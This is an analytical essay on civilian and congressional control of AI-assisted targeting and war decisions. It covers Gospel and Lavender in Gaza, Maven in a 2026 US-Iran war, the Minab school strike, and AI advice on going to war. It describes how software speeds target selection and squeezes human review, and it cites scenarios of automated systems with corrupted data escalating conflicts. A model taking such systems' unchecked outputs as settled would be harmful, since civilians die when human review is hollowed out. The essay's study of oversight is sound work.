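Omand is right about responsibility, since the pressure on analysts came from superiors who counted targets. But the software made that pressure much more dangerous. When analysts found 50 targets a year, they could not have met a commander's demand for hundreds a day. Gospel and Lavender made it possible to meet that demand, with less checking.

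### What ministers decided

Some of the pressure came from elected leaders. On 9 October 2023 the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told ministers that the air force had attacked 1,500 targets. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, banged on the table and asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the IDF did not have 5,000 approved targets. "I'm not interested in targets," Netanyahu said, and told him to take down houses.

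The Israeli columnist Nahum Barnea reported this exchange from his own sources, and two outlets strongly critical of the war relayed it with different figures. The Libertarian Institute's *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (2025) gives 1,500 targets a day, while Peoples Dispatch's *Bomb with everything you have* gives 1,500 in two days. The second figure fits the air force's published count much better.

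If Barnea's account is right, Halevi used the approval process to resist a politician who wanted more bombing than it allowed. As with the American boat strikes, the pressure for more force came from civilians. The defence minister, Yoav Gallant, was no more restrictive. Elliott cites Gallant's statement that he was removing all restraints on the troops.

Political leaders could want more strikes without approving a limit of 20 civilians. The senior officer who explained the change to the New York Times attributed it to the military's leadership. The war cabinet, a small group of ministers that ran the campaign, was not formed until 11 October, so it could not have approved the first order in advance. Netanyahu's existing cabinet could have, but no public record shows that it voted on the limit, was told of it or reviewed it later. American commanders, by contrast, had agreed such numbers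 with the president beforehand.

Ministers did debate other matters at length. Reported minutes of their first meeting after the attack, in The Times of Israel's *‘Ignore them’*, show ministers and Halevi arguing over whether the return of the hostages should be an official aim of the war. In August 2025 the security cabinet voted to take over Gaza City despite strong objections from Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir (Ynet's *Cabinet backs full Gaza takeover despite IDF chief’s objections*). Civilians could therefore overrule the army when they chose to. Huntington would have approved of leaving the limits on bystander deaths to officers, as a matter of professional technique. Leaving them to officers is harder to defend on Cohen's view, because how many bystanders a state will kill to reach one junior militant is a political question.

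Legal control is just as hard to trace. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025) describes the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, and the military advocate general, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, as heads of the legal establishment responsible for legal approval. Neither is known to have published an opinion on the limits. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, says lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the software had proposed. But Halevi said after leaving office that legal advice had "not once" inhibited military operations (Dawn's *Former Israeli army chief says over 200,000 killed or injured in Gaza*). Lawyers may have stopped individual strikes without objecting to the rules behind them.

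In 2015 the IDF invited two American legal scholars to visit its headquarters, interview commanders and see how they used legal advice in their decisions, as one of the scholars recalls in the Lieber Institute's *Inside IDF Targeting*. But Omand noted in 2024 that the IDF had given nobody independent access to the new software. Israeli voters learned of the 7 October order from an American newspaper more than a year after it took effect.

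## The 2026 Iran war and the Maven targeting system

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders had software that suggested targets, as Israeli officers had in Gaza. Their defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to free them from restrictive rules. The attackers chose when the war began, unlike Israel on 7 October 2023. American officers had spent months, and in some cases years, planning their part of it, Operation Epic Fury, so the enemy's speed could not explain any failure to check something before the first missile landed.

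### Who decided what

President Donald Trump gave the final order at 3.38 p.m. Washington time on Friday 27 February. He was aboard Air Force One, close to landing in Texas, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the Iran conflict was launched* (2026). The order went through Hegseth to Central Command. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, read it out at a briefing on 2 March: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*).

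The attack began nine hours and 37 minutes later, at 9.45 in the morning in Tehran. Within the executive branch, the decision to use force was fully under civilian control, because an elected president made it and had hours to change his mind. Israel influenced the timing. Caine said the daylight start depended on a "trigger event" that Israeli forces carried out with help from American intelligence.

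Below that first decision, authority was spread more widely:

| Decision | Who made it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to go to war | Trump | The time and wording of the order |
| War aims | Trump and Hegseth | Destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and keep it from getting nuclear weapons |
| How many forces to send | Trump and Hegseth, from options the military drew up | Broad descriptions of the build-up |
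| How to adjust the plan as the war went on | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command | Categories of target, such as air defences and launch sites |
| Whether to hit a particular target | Usually a three-star commander | Nothing about who approved which target |
| How long to fight | Trump | No date in advance; a ceasefire in early April |

The rank in the fifth row comes from a former senior defence official, who described the usual process to the Washington Post. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it and a three-star commander normally approves it, though a sensitive target can go to someone more senior. The Philadelphia Inquirer published the Post's investigation as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

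Hegseth promised at the 2 March briefing that the war would have "no stupid rules of engagement". He did not say which rules he meant, and the government has not published the ones that applied. On 5 March he said that Central Command's authorities "through the president and myself are maxed out", according to Rev's *Hegseth Briefing at US Central Command*. Taken literally, this means that the president and Hegseth, both civilians, had delegated every approval they could.

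They had tried something similar in the 2025 campaign against the Houthis, soon after Hegseth's directive loosening control of air strikes. General Alex Grynkewich, then director of operations for the Joint Staff, said the president had delegated authority through Hegseth to the operational commander, and that this let forces attack faster and react to opportunities. The Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US* (2026) also quotes Emily Harding, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, who thinks it "a good thing to constrain the warfighter as little as possible".

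On 2 March Hegseth said that the president set the tempo. Three days later he said that "we set the tempo", led by the commander on the ground. Both could be true if Trump decided how long the war lasted and Cooper decided how many targets to hit each day. Cooper's decision would then have affected the quality of every approval below him more than Trump's did, because the daily number of targets determines how long anyone can look at each one.

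In a memo to his forces dated 26 May, which became public in June, Admiral Cooper urged more restraint than Hegseth, the civilian above him, had urged in public. Cooper told them to distinguish civilians from fighters in "every target nomination" and wrote that the law of armed conflict was "not a constraint on our lethality". Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) contrasts the memo with Hegseth's promise in March of "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies", which led lawmakers to ask whether Hegseth was calling for war crimes. Cooper's spokesman described the memo as a general reminder. The published passages restate existing law and do not change who may approve a strike or what evidence they need.

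### From sensor data to a proposed strike

Project Maven began in 2017 with a narrow problem. Analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, so engineers trained software to point out objects of interest. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told this history to a House subcommittee on 14 May (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds, now does far more than watch video. Combining his account with those of the Washington Post and of Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, gives roughly this sequence:

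1. Maven takes in surveillance, intercepted signals, logistics records and commercial data.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects such as people or vehicles.
3. A language model relates those objects to other information and drafts an intelligence report.
4. The system suggests a target, with precise coordinates and a place in an order of priority.
5. Software recommends which aircraft or artillery within range should make the attack.
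6. Analysts vet the target, lawyers review it and a commander approves or rejects it.
7. After the strike, AI tools help to assess the damage.

Allen told ABC News what the language model adds (Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). He said that a model in 2019 could detect 20 people in a photograph, while a current one can also determine that none of them was there the day before and that they are standing beside a vehicle with a known range. He was describing military AI in general, so Maven may not have all of these capabilities.

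The language model in the American version was Claude, made by Anthropic. The Pentagon was removing it because Anthropic would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The restriction on weapons would not have changed this sequence even if the Pentagon had accepted it, because a person approves the strike in step six. Most of the software's influence comes earlier, when it selects and ranks what that person will see.

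Maven also works alongside older records. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating it. Software that relies on an old entry will repeat the mistakes in it at greater speed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on military AI, told the Post that feeding the model "current and accurate data" was the biggest challenge.

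### What "days into seconds" measures

Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". On the next page of his statement, he said that synchronising targeting in Central Command's region took hours rather than weeks. He did not define either period.

The first figure probably refers to searching. In March Cooper said that AI tools sifted "vast amounts of data in seconds" and that some processes that once took hours or days now took seconds. Synchronising presumably means getting several headquarters to agree on which forces will hit which targets, and in what order, so it could still take hours even if every search is instant. Neither figure measures how long a commander spends deciding whether to attack.

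The figure of 13,000 is also ambiguous. It counts the targets that American forces struck with the system's help, which might have been anything from finding a target to displaying it on a map. The Israeli military's figure of 12,000 targets for Gospel was ambiguous in the same way.

Speeding up the search for targets can put pressure on human review even if nobody changes the review process. Suppose that finding a target takes 48 hours, and that checking and approving it takes one. The review is about 2 per cent of the total, so an officer who wanted to save time would try to shorten the search. If software then finds the target in ten seconds, the same hour of review is more than 99 per cent of the total, and the only way left to save much time is to shorten the review.

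### A target every 86 seconds

Caine said that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person approving 1,000 targets in that time, without sleep, would have had 86 seconds for each. Caine named three officers of three-star rank, who led the army, naval and air forces under Cooper. If those three had divided the targets equally, they would have had about four minutes for each. Ten people would have had about 14 minutes for each.

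Trump told *Time* in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, because "it's a decision that a president has to make". He could decide whether to wage a war, but he could not decide individually on 1,000 targets in a day.

The calculation is misleading in one respect, because officials could approve the first day's targets before the attack began. Caine described hundreds of them as "pre-planned". During the 30-day military build-up, one approver working eight hours a day would have had about 14 minutes per target, the same as ten approvers working around the clock during the attack. At that pace, Hegseth could have read the 50 most sensitive files in 12 hours. A senior civilian therefore had time before the war to take part in individual decisions.

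Approving targets in advance creates a different problem, because the facts can change after the officer signs. Suppose that one military site in 100 passes into civilian use each year. A month-old record would be wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000, but a ten-year-old record would be wrong in almost one in ten. If 100 of the 1,000 targets rest on records that old, about ten of them would now be civilian.

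Rechecking can take little work by comparison. At 20 minutes a target, 42 analysts could go through all 1,000 in one working day. These figures are invented, and a real check could take much longer if analysts had to wait for new satellite images. Planners also added hundreds of sites in the last weeks before the war. But the three people who told the Post that older targets might not have received updated vetting blamed the operation's speed and scale, both of which the American government had chosen.

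The pace later fell. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, an average of about 410 a day after the first day, or one every three and a half minutes. Approvers had more time per target on average, but the later targets probably included more missile launchers that had moved since the planning, and approvers had less time to decide on those.

### The school at Minab

Missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, about an hour after the attack began, according to the provincial governor. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and said an American air strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026) reports at least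 157 dead and at least 95 wounded.

The Iranian authorities put the number of dead at 168, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Their early breakdown does not add up, since it lists at least 110 schoolchildren but also 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. Iranian state media have also given totals of 175 and 182.

The school building was once inside the compound of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, which showed that the school was walled off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school had also had a website for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

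The missile seems to have hit its intended target. Satellite images showed at least seven explosions in a line about 325 metres long, a pattern that fits an attack on the whole compound. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the building was on the approved list as a factory. Another knew only that an arms depot in the area was a target. The most likely error was therefore misidentifying the building, which a more accurate weapon would not have prevented.

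A preliminary American assessment reached a similar view, finding the United States at fault, and the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Out-of-date intelligence was at least part of the cause. Sources told Cohen, in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that information about possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

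Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting until 2025, called the attack a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards" in The Intercept (2026). He said targeters commonly begin with outdated imagery but are supposed to treat it as only a starting point.

#### What AI did and did not do

American planners used Maven to suggest, locate and rank targets for the war. The Pentagon has released nothing to show whether Maven proposed the school, whether it moved the school up the list, or what the approving officer saw on the screen. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. His assessment is very probably right, but it does not explain how the school came up for that person's decision.

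The mistake could have happened without artificial intelligence. The former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades, and that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. In 1999 American forces, relying on flawed intelligence, bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin", a remark that TRT World recalled after Minab.

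Maven could still have contributed without choosing the school. A person familiar with the targeting process told the Post that the volume of targets passing through the database might have overwhelmed the analysts who kept it current. If software helped to create that volume, it made an outdated record more likely to go unnoticed. Investigators could test this by finding out when the school's entry was last updated, whether and when Maven suggested the school as a target, how many other files the analysts handled that week and how long the approver spent on the school's file.

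The warnings don't fit easily with the usual account of automation bias. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts appeared in the platform officers use to develop targets. If that is right, a computer displayed a correct warning and senior people overrode it. They were in the loop, with the authority and a reason to stop the strike. Requiring one more person's approval might have changed nothing, but a rule that locked old targets until somebody rechecked them would probably have saved the school.

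Ben Rhodes, Barack Obama's former deputy national security adviser, blamed Hegseth's looser rules of engagement. There is little evidence for this. No American rules would permit a strike on a building that officers knew to be a working school, and even a strict limit on civilian deaths does little to protect civilians if the staff believe they are attacking a factory. The rules would matter if an earlier version had required fresh intelligence and the "maximum authorities" let commanders waive it themselves. Nobody outside the government can check, because both sets of rules are secret.

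### What Congress could find out

An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, according to the agency's reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A general from outside Central Command led the formal investigation and submitted his findings to the command in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of the inquiry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By 23 October the Pentagon had still not published it.

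Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers. The Pentagon had also not ordered the last stage of the standard damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the available intelligence on a strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry replaced this stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. One source thought both reviews could have run at the same time. Commanders were still attacking Iran in July without access to interviews that might have helped them avoid a similar mistake.

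The investigator was independent, but the command whose strike he was examining controlled what happened to his report. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported on 13 July that about two dozen Democratic senators had written to Hegseth and Cooper asking for an unclassified account. Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth on 13 October to ask for a publication date.

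Lawmakers knew even less about the software. In early March, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was asked whether a person always approved American strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he told NOTUS for *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, adding that he was busy and was not looking for such detail. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Congress needed much more information and that he would push for classified briefings. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a human was always in the loop, but he did not explain what information he was relying on.

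In the Senate, Mark Kelly complained that Congress had set no clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations. At a hearing on 30 April, Kirsten Gillibrand told Hegseth that she had not yet heard him promise that AI would not "make final targeting determinations".

It was reasonable to want this promise, but it was easy to give. Cooper had said in March that humans would always make the final decision, and Trump had said much the same to *Time*. Their assurances could be accurate and the Minab strike could still have happened as Cohen's sources described it. Gillibrand would have learned more by asking how old the intelligence on a target is allowed to be, who can override a warning about it, and how many of Maven's suggestions commanders reject. A rejection rate close to zero would suggest that either the suggestions or the reviews needed closer examination.

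Congress came nearer to this at a hearing on 16 September. Witnesses told members that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. By then the war was more than six months old. (Members had also begun to write bills.)

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gave Congress more direct power over the war itself. It requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after a further 60 days unless Congress approves. The president can take up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it. The war began on 28 February, so the 60 days ran out around 1 May, the day after Hegseth's Senate hearing. According to an ABC News headline beside Lee's article, Hegseth held that the deadline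 did not apply because of the ceasefire.

That argument would be stronger if the shooting had stopped. American forces attacked Iranian missile sites and boats in the weeks before Cooper's memo became public, and were still carrying out strikes in July. If a ceasefire suspends the deadline while strikes continue, a president can keep fighting at a low level without ever asking Congress for a vote. The law depends on Congress learning what the armed forces are doing and then insisting on a decision, but in this war Congress struggled even to find out what they were doing.

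### Does a shared screen centralise control?

Stanley's testimony also offers a reason not to worry about delegation. He said that Maven gave decision-makers a "single-pane-of-glass", from the operator in the field up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president. More than 50,000 people use the system. If a president can see what an operator sees, the technology that speeds up war may also let a civilian oversee its details again.

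This is a serious argument, and the earlier cases support it. In the invented example of a missile approaching a ship, a defence minister needed 680 seconds to decide, of which reporting and transmitting took 360. If a shared screen cuts each of those two steps to five seconds, the total falls to 330. That is still far too slow for a missile that allows 60 seconds, but the minister can now decide about any threat that allows five and a half minutes, instead of needing more than eleven.

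A shared display could also have exposed the error on the USS Vincennes, because Admiral Less in Bahrain might have noticed from the ship's own data that the supposed attacker was climbing. In Feaver's terms, a shared screen reduces some of the officers' information advantage, since a president can look at the drone footage and no longer has to accept a general's summary of it.

Software can also apply a civilian's decision everywhere at once. If Hegseth banned attacks on sites whose intelligence was more than 90 days old, engineers could set Maven to stop all 50,000 users from sending those targets forward the same afternoon, and he would not have to review any files himself. Written rules of engagement pass through many headquarters, and each one can interpret them a little differently. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western armed forces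 cannot keep their present standard of human oversight at machine speed, and should redesign oversight so that the same technology strengthens it.

But a president who can see more targets does not have more time to review them. Suppose he sets aside one hour a day for 1,000 targets. He can spend 3.6 seconds on each, or five minutes on each of 12. If ten of the 1,000 are wrongly labelled and he picks his 12 at random, he has about an 11 per cent chance of reviewing at least one of the ten. He would then have to recognise a mistake that analysts had already missed.

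A president could choose better than at random by asking only for the doubtful cases, if the system can identify them. A filter for targets near schools would not have found the school at Minab if the database listed it as a factory, and a president looking at the shared screen would have seen the same wrong label as everyone else. The Vincennes case was different because the ship's computer had the right altitude and people passed on the wrong one, so seeing the original data would have helped. At Minab the original data was apparently wrong. A filter for old intelligence would have worked better, but senior commanders already had warnings of that kind and went ahead.

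Summers distinguishes between the legal adviser, who under British doctrine answers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and the policy adviser, who answers whether they should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose help the government needs to end the war. A minister is better placed to judge those risks than to spot a misidentified building, so civilians' limited time would do the most good there. A shared screen might reasonably send politically sensitive targets to civilians, while a fixed rule sends targets based on outdated intelligence back to analysts.

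Leaders use the screen this way only if they want to. Lyndon Johnson and his advisers chose bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch, with much poorer information than Maven provides. Trump and Hegseth had better information and chose to give Cooper the widest authority they could. The shared screen also makes delegating easier to defend, because an officer who can see what headquarters sees has less reason to ask for permission.

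Stanley told Congress how many people use Maven, but not how often anyone above Cooper had used it to stop a strike.

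## AI advice on whether to go to war

In the Iran war, software helped officers choose targets after Donald Trump had decided to attack. Software could also influence a decision to use force in the first place. A leader might read an AI system's assessment of a threat, choose from the options it had ranked and sign the order. The leader would keep every formal power, but much of the judging would have happened before he or she saw the options.

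Australia's Department of Defence funded a research project on AI advice about whether to go to war. Toni Erskine of the Australian National University led the project, which began in 2022, and ran its two workshops with Steven Miller of Harvard. Lawyers, engineers, philosophers, mathematicians and army officers took part, and they discussed their draft recommendations with senior Australian officials.

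### Two routes and four concerns

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could be involved in deciding whether to go to war. In automated self-defence, a machine calculates and carries out a response to an apparent attack, and that response amounts to starting a war. This might happen when uncrewed submarines or aircraft from rival states meet, or when software responds to a cyber attack. In decision support, the software only predicts or recommends, and a person decides.

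Automated self-defence is a form of pre-delegation in which a machine takes the place of the general or the ship's officer. Someone grants the authority, sets the conditions and can withdraw it. Decision support is harder to trace because nobody gives an adviser permission to use force. An intelligence agency can install a new forecasting tool without a minister signing anything, even if the tool later changes what the minister believes about an enemy. A parliament then has no grant of authority to inspect or revoke.

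The project organised its work around four concerns:

- Displaced judgement. States try to deter each other on the assumption that people, with human fears and hesitations, will decide how to respond. A machine may miss a signal that a person would understand.
- Automation bias. Leaders and their staff may defer to the software, and gradually lose the skill to judge for themselves.
- Opacity. A government may be unable to explain to its own citizens, or to other states, why it went to war.
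- Changed organisations. New systems reroute information, and may bypass people in the chain of command who used to check it.

### What governments already do

Most writing about AI advice on whether to go to war is prediction. In *Technology and tactics* (2026), the engineers Assaad and Williams write that, to their knowledge, no state uses AI decision support in deciding whether to go to war, except indirectly, through intelligence collection and analysis. Erskine and Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024) also described AI's effect on these decisions as limited and indirect. Two years later, they still call direct use "speculative", though they expect it soon.

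AI has been used to inform decisions about war indirectly, by predicting attacks. Between 2019 and 2021 American special forces and Silicon Valley contractors built a system called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan from weather data, social media, news reports and satellite images. It was reportedly right about 70 per cent of the time. Rhombus Power, a consultancy, says its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. That claim is weak evidence of the models' accuracy without a count of the invasions they predicted that did not happen.

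Military planners are also buying language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for tools such as Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that Scale AI adapted for planning and for studying adversaries. Another is Thunderforge, a prototype that drafts operations plans and tests them in simulated wargames, initially for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Commands like these draw up the options from which a president chooses. If Thunderforge drafts an option that reaches the White House, AI will have influenced a decision on war even if the president and his or her advisers don't use it themselves.

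Ordinary software has already disrupted discussions of an attack. In 2025 senior American officials used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss imminent strikes on Yemen, and accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had saved the wrong number after an automatic suggestion. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, point out that the encryption worked perfectly, but nobody had checked whether the app suited the job.

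Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI "inevitable" because AI has spread through courts, medicine and aviation, states fear falling behind their rivals, and technology companies now want military customers. OpenAI dropped its ban on most military uses in January 2024, and Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. These are good reasons to expect wider use, but they don't make it inevitable, because states can decline a military technology when they think the risk is too high. Erskine and Miller also report that governments have almost unanimously refused to let AI decide on nuclear use, even though automation could make retaliation more certain.

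### Deeks on machines that start a war by mistake

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, studies wars that automated systems could start in error. Her scenarios include a system that its developers trained badly, one whose data a hostile state has corrupted, and two countries' systems that work as designed but provoke each other. In one example involving uncrewed submarines, the fighting escalates partly because a machine cannot recognize a warning shot.

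Assaad and Williams report that a 2020 wargaming study by Wong and colleagues found AI-enabled systems poor at understanding human signals of deterrence, which made escalation more likely. Current systems may read these signals better. But a warning shot works only if the other side recognises it as one, and a navy cannot test its software against an enemy's real intentions.

Deeks argues that a mistaken attack of this kind would probably break international law unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or the state had another recognised excuse. To use the mistake defence, a state would need to show that it had taken care beforehand. Erskine's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, includes her advice to Australia's defence department. She suggests contracts that let the department see a supplier's training data and the system's limits,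 and tests of how allied systems behave when they face each other as opponents. She also wants senior leaders to say clearly whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to a machine, and by what standard.

The advice AI gives senior leaders matters most for civilian control. If those leaders don't specify the threshold for a response, the engineer who sets it in effect writes part of the country's policy on starting wars.

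A machine's mistake need not become a war, however. Sinking an uncrewed submarine kills nobody, and both governments could still treat it as an accident. Deeks thinks adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error, which would make that harder. Speed would too. If two countries' cyber defences answered each other every 20 seconds, they could trade 34 attacks in the 680 seconds that the defence minister in the earlier missile example needed to decide. Ministers could prevent this by allowing the software one response and requiring a person to approve any other, though this would slow the defence if the attack were real.

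### How a leader can sign a decision that others have made

Decision-support systems advise people and do not fire weapons themselves. Assaad and Williams imagine one for a leader facing a possible war. Some models monitor sensor networks for departures from peacetime conditions, such as missile launches or heavier traffic on strategic routes. Others search intelligence, media reports and transcripts of communications for anything unusual. Both sets of models contribute to a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to further models that suggest strategies for using force. The leader also has human advisers and may ignore the system entirely.

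#### Choosing the data and the objective

The people who build and install such a system make their choices long before the crisis. Müller and colleagues divide those involved into developers, who create the software; users, such as ministers and generals; and integrators, who fit it into the government's existing way of working. Integrators may be project managers, lawyers or interface designers. They explain the users' needs to the developers and the software's limits to the users.

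An earlier version of the article, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht's *Integrators at War* (2025), describes the usual order of work. Political and military officials discuss a problem, then agree on a specification with developers and integrators. The developers build a model with data from the intelligence services and test it. The integrators connect it to the government's other sources of advice and train the users. A minister who misses the first meeting may not see the system again until it is ready to give advice.

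The training data limits what the system can detect. Sarah Logan, another member of the project, warns that intelligence agencies cannot easily examine the data behind commercial language models, and that this data is mostly English text from the internet. Such a model's answers might reflect what Western commentators thought an adversary wanted much more than what the adversary's own officials thought.

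The choice of objective is even more political. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, asks whether success for Ukraine would mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. He also cites NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya. Good software would have correctly predicted a quick victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but the country then fell apart.

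The invented figures below show how the definition of success changes the advice. An adversary has built missile sites near the border, and the software estimates the results of three responses:

| Option | Chance of removing the missile sites within a month | Chance of no fighting a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and talks | 5% | 60% |
| Limited air strike | 50% | 35% |
| Full air campaign | 85% | 20% |

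The air campaign ranks first if developers define success as removing the sites and last if they define it as peace a year later, even though the estimates are the same.

#### Choosing the options on the screen

An integrator who wants to save the leader time might hide any option with less than a 25 per cent chance of success. If success means removing the sites, sanctions and talks would be hidden, and the leader would choose freely between two kinds of attack. The official record would show that an elected person made the decision, but whoever set the cut-off would already have ruled out the only option that didn't involve force.

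Human staff can also leave talks off a list of options, but a minister can at least ask a general in the room why. If an AI system omits talks because of a number in a settings file, the general may not know that the number is there.

#### Attaching a level of confidence

Suppose the software detects 95 per cent of real preparations for an attack, and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of weeks when no attack is coming. Officials could fairly tell a leader that it is 95 per cent accurate. If the adversary really prepares an attack in one week out of 200, the chance that any particular warning is true is

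(0.95 × 0.005) ÷ (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.09.

A leader who was told the software was 95 per cent accurate might order a pre-emptive strike on a warning that was 91 per cent likely to be false. The mistake would be in the briefing, which left out how rare such attacks are. The software would have made only the errors its designers expected.

A second opinion helps only if it rests on different evidence. If an equally accurate system using entirely separate data gave the same warning, the chance of a real attack would rise to about 64 per cent. If the second system used the same data and made the same errors, the chance would stay at 9 per cent. In the system that Assaad and Williams imagine, the suggested strategies depend on the threat analysis that the leader has just read. A detailed plan for responding to an attack could make the attack seem more likely without adding any evidence.

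#### Questioning the result

Someone must have the time, knowledge and standing to challenge the advice. Erskine and Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, warn in Erskine's report that a state can make one person's automation bias part of its procedures by cutting the time it allows for checks. Officials may eventually regard the checks as redundant. Davis wants experts on the adversary and on war to have the central roles in the process, with enough technical training to understand the software. She thinks people with mainly technical skills cannot adequately replace them.

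Officials would also struggle to learn from mistakes. Müller and colleagues contrast AI advice on war with military codes. An armed force knows what it wants from a code, and learns that the code has failed when the enemy acts on a secret message. But if a leader attacks first because software predicted an invasion, nobody can find out whether the invasion would have come.

The most important warnings are the hardest to check, because a government that goes to war over a warning can't find out whether the predicted attack would have happened. When leaders ignore a warning, officials can wait and see. Suppose the software gives 20 warnings and a government acts on the five most alarming. Analysts can then score the other 15, but not the five that led to war. Officials could therefore come to trust the software's strong warnings because of its good record on mild ones, even though nobody has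 been able to test the strong ones.

### Erskine on misplaced responsibility and false certainty

Erskine fears that people will treat a fluent AI system as though it could bear responsibility for a decision, and so feel less responsible themselves. She calls this the risk of misplaced responsibility. A leader who would hesitate to order an attack on their own judgment might be tempted to order one that "the system" had recommended.

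She also describes a "risk of predicted permissibility". Under international law and the ethics of war, leaders have to make uncertain judgements, such as whether an attack is coming, whether force is the last resort and whether a war would do more harm than good. Software may produce one confident prediction instead. A war that looked doubtful when advisers disagreed could then appear justified. If many states reasoned this way, the international norms against starting wars would weaken.

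Leaders can be too certain without AI. Britain's Iraq Inquiry found that the government had presented the threat from Iraqi weapons with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. Erskine's case would be stronger with evidence that leaders defer more to software than to intelligence chiefs. Still, an intelligence chief has a reputation to lose and can express doubt when a minister asks. A numerical estimate from software can look neutral even when its assumptions are just as open to dispute.

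Her remedies include teaching leaders that such systems produce guesses from data, stating in rules that political and military leaders remain responsible, and designing screens that remind users of the software's limits. She also wants international norms on whether and when a state may use AI in judging the case for war.

Such norms barely exist. Erskine and Miller note that the American-led declaration on military AI, which 51 countries had signed by November 2023, focuses on weapons. A 2024 summit in Seoul produced a broader document, supported by 61 states. It mentions the risks of miscalculation and of a lower threshold for conflict, but it is not binding. Governments may be slow to go further because rules on how they decide to go to war would intrude on a power they guard closely.

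### Opacity and democratic legitimacy

A government that takes a country to war should be able to tell voters why. Erskine and Miller fear that a state relying on machine learning may be unable to explain its decision adequately, or even understand it fully. These systems find their own patterns in data, and their developers often cannot say how a system reached a particular result. Voters and members of parliament would hear a conclusion without an argument they could dispute.

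Secrecy already causes some of this harm, as it did with Eisenhower's nuclear instructions. But officials had written those instructions in words, so historians could judge them once the government released them. If a government released a 2026 neural network in 2066, historians would have billions of numbers and might still not know why it rated an attack as likely. They would learn more from a log like the one The Space Review proposes for missile defence, especially if it recorded which options the software had hidden from the leader.

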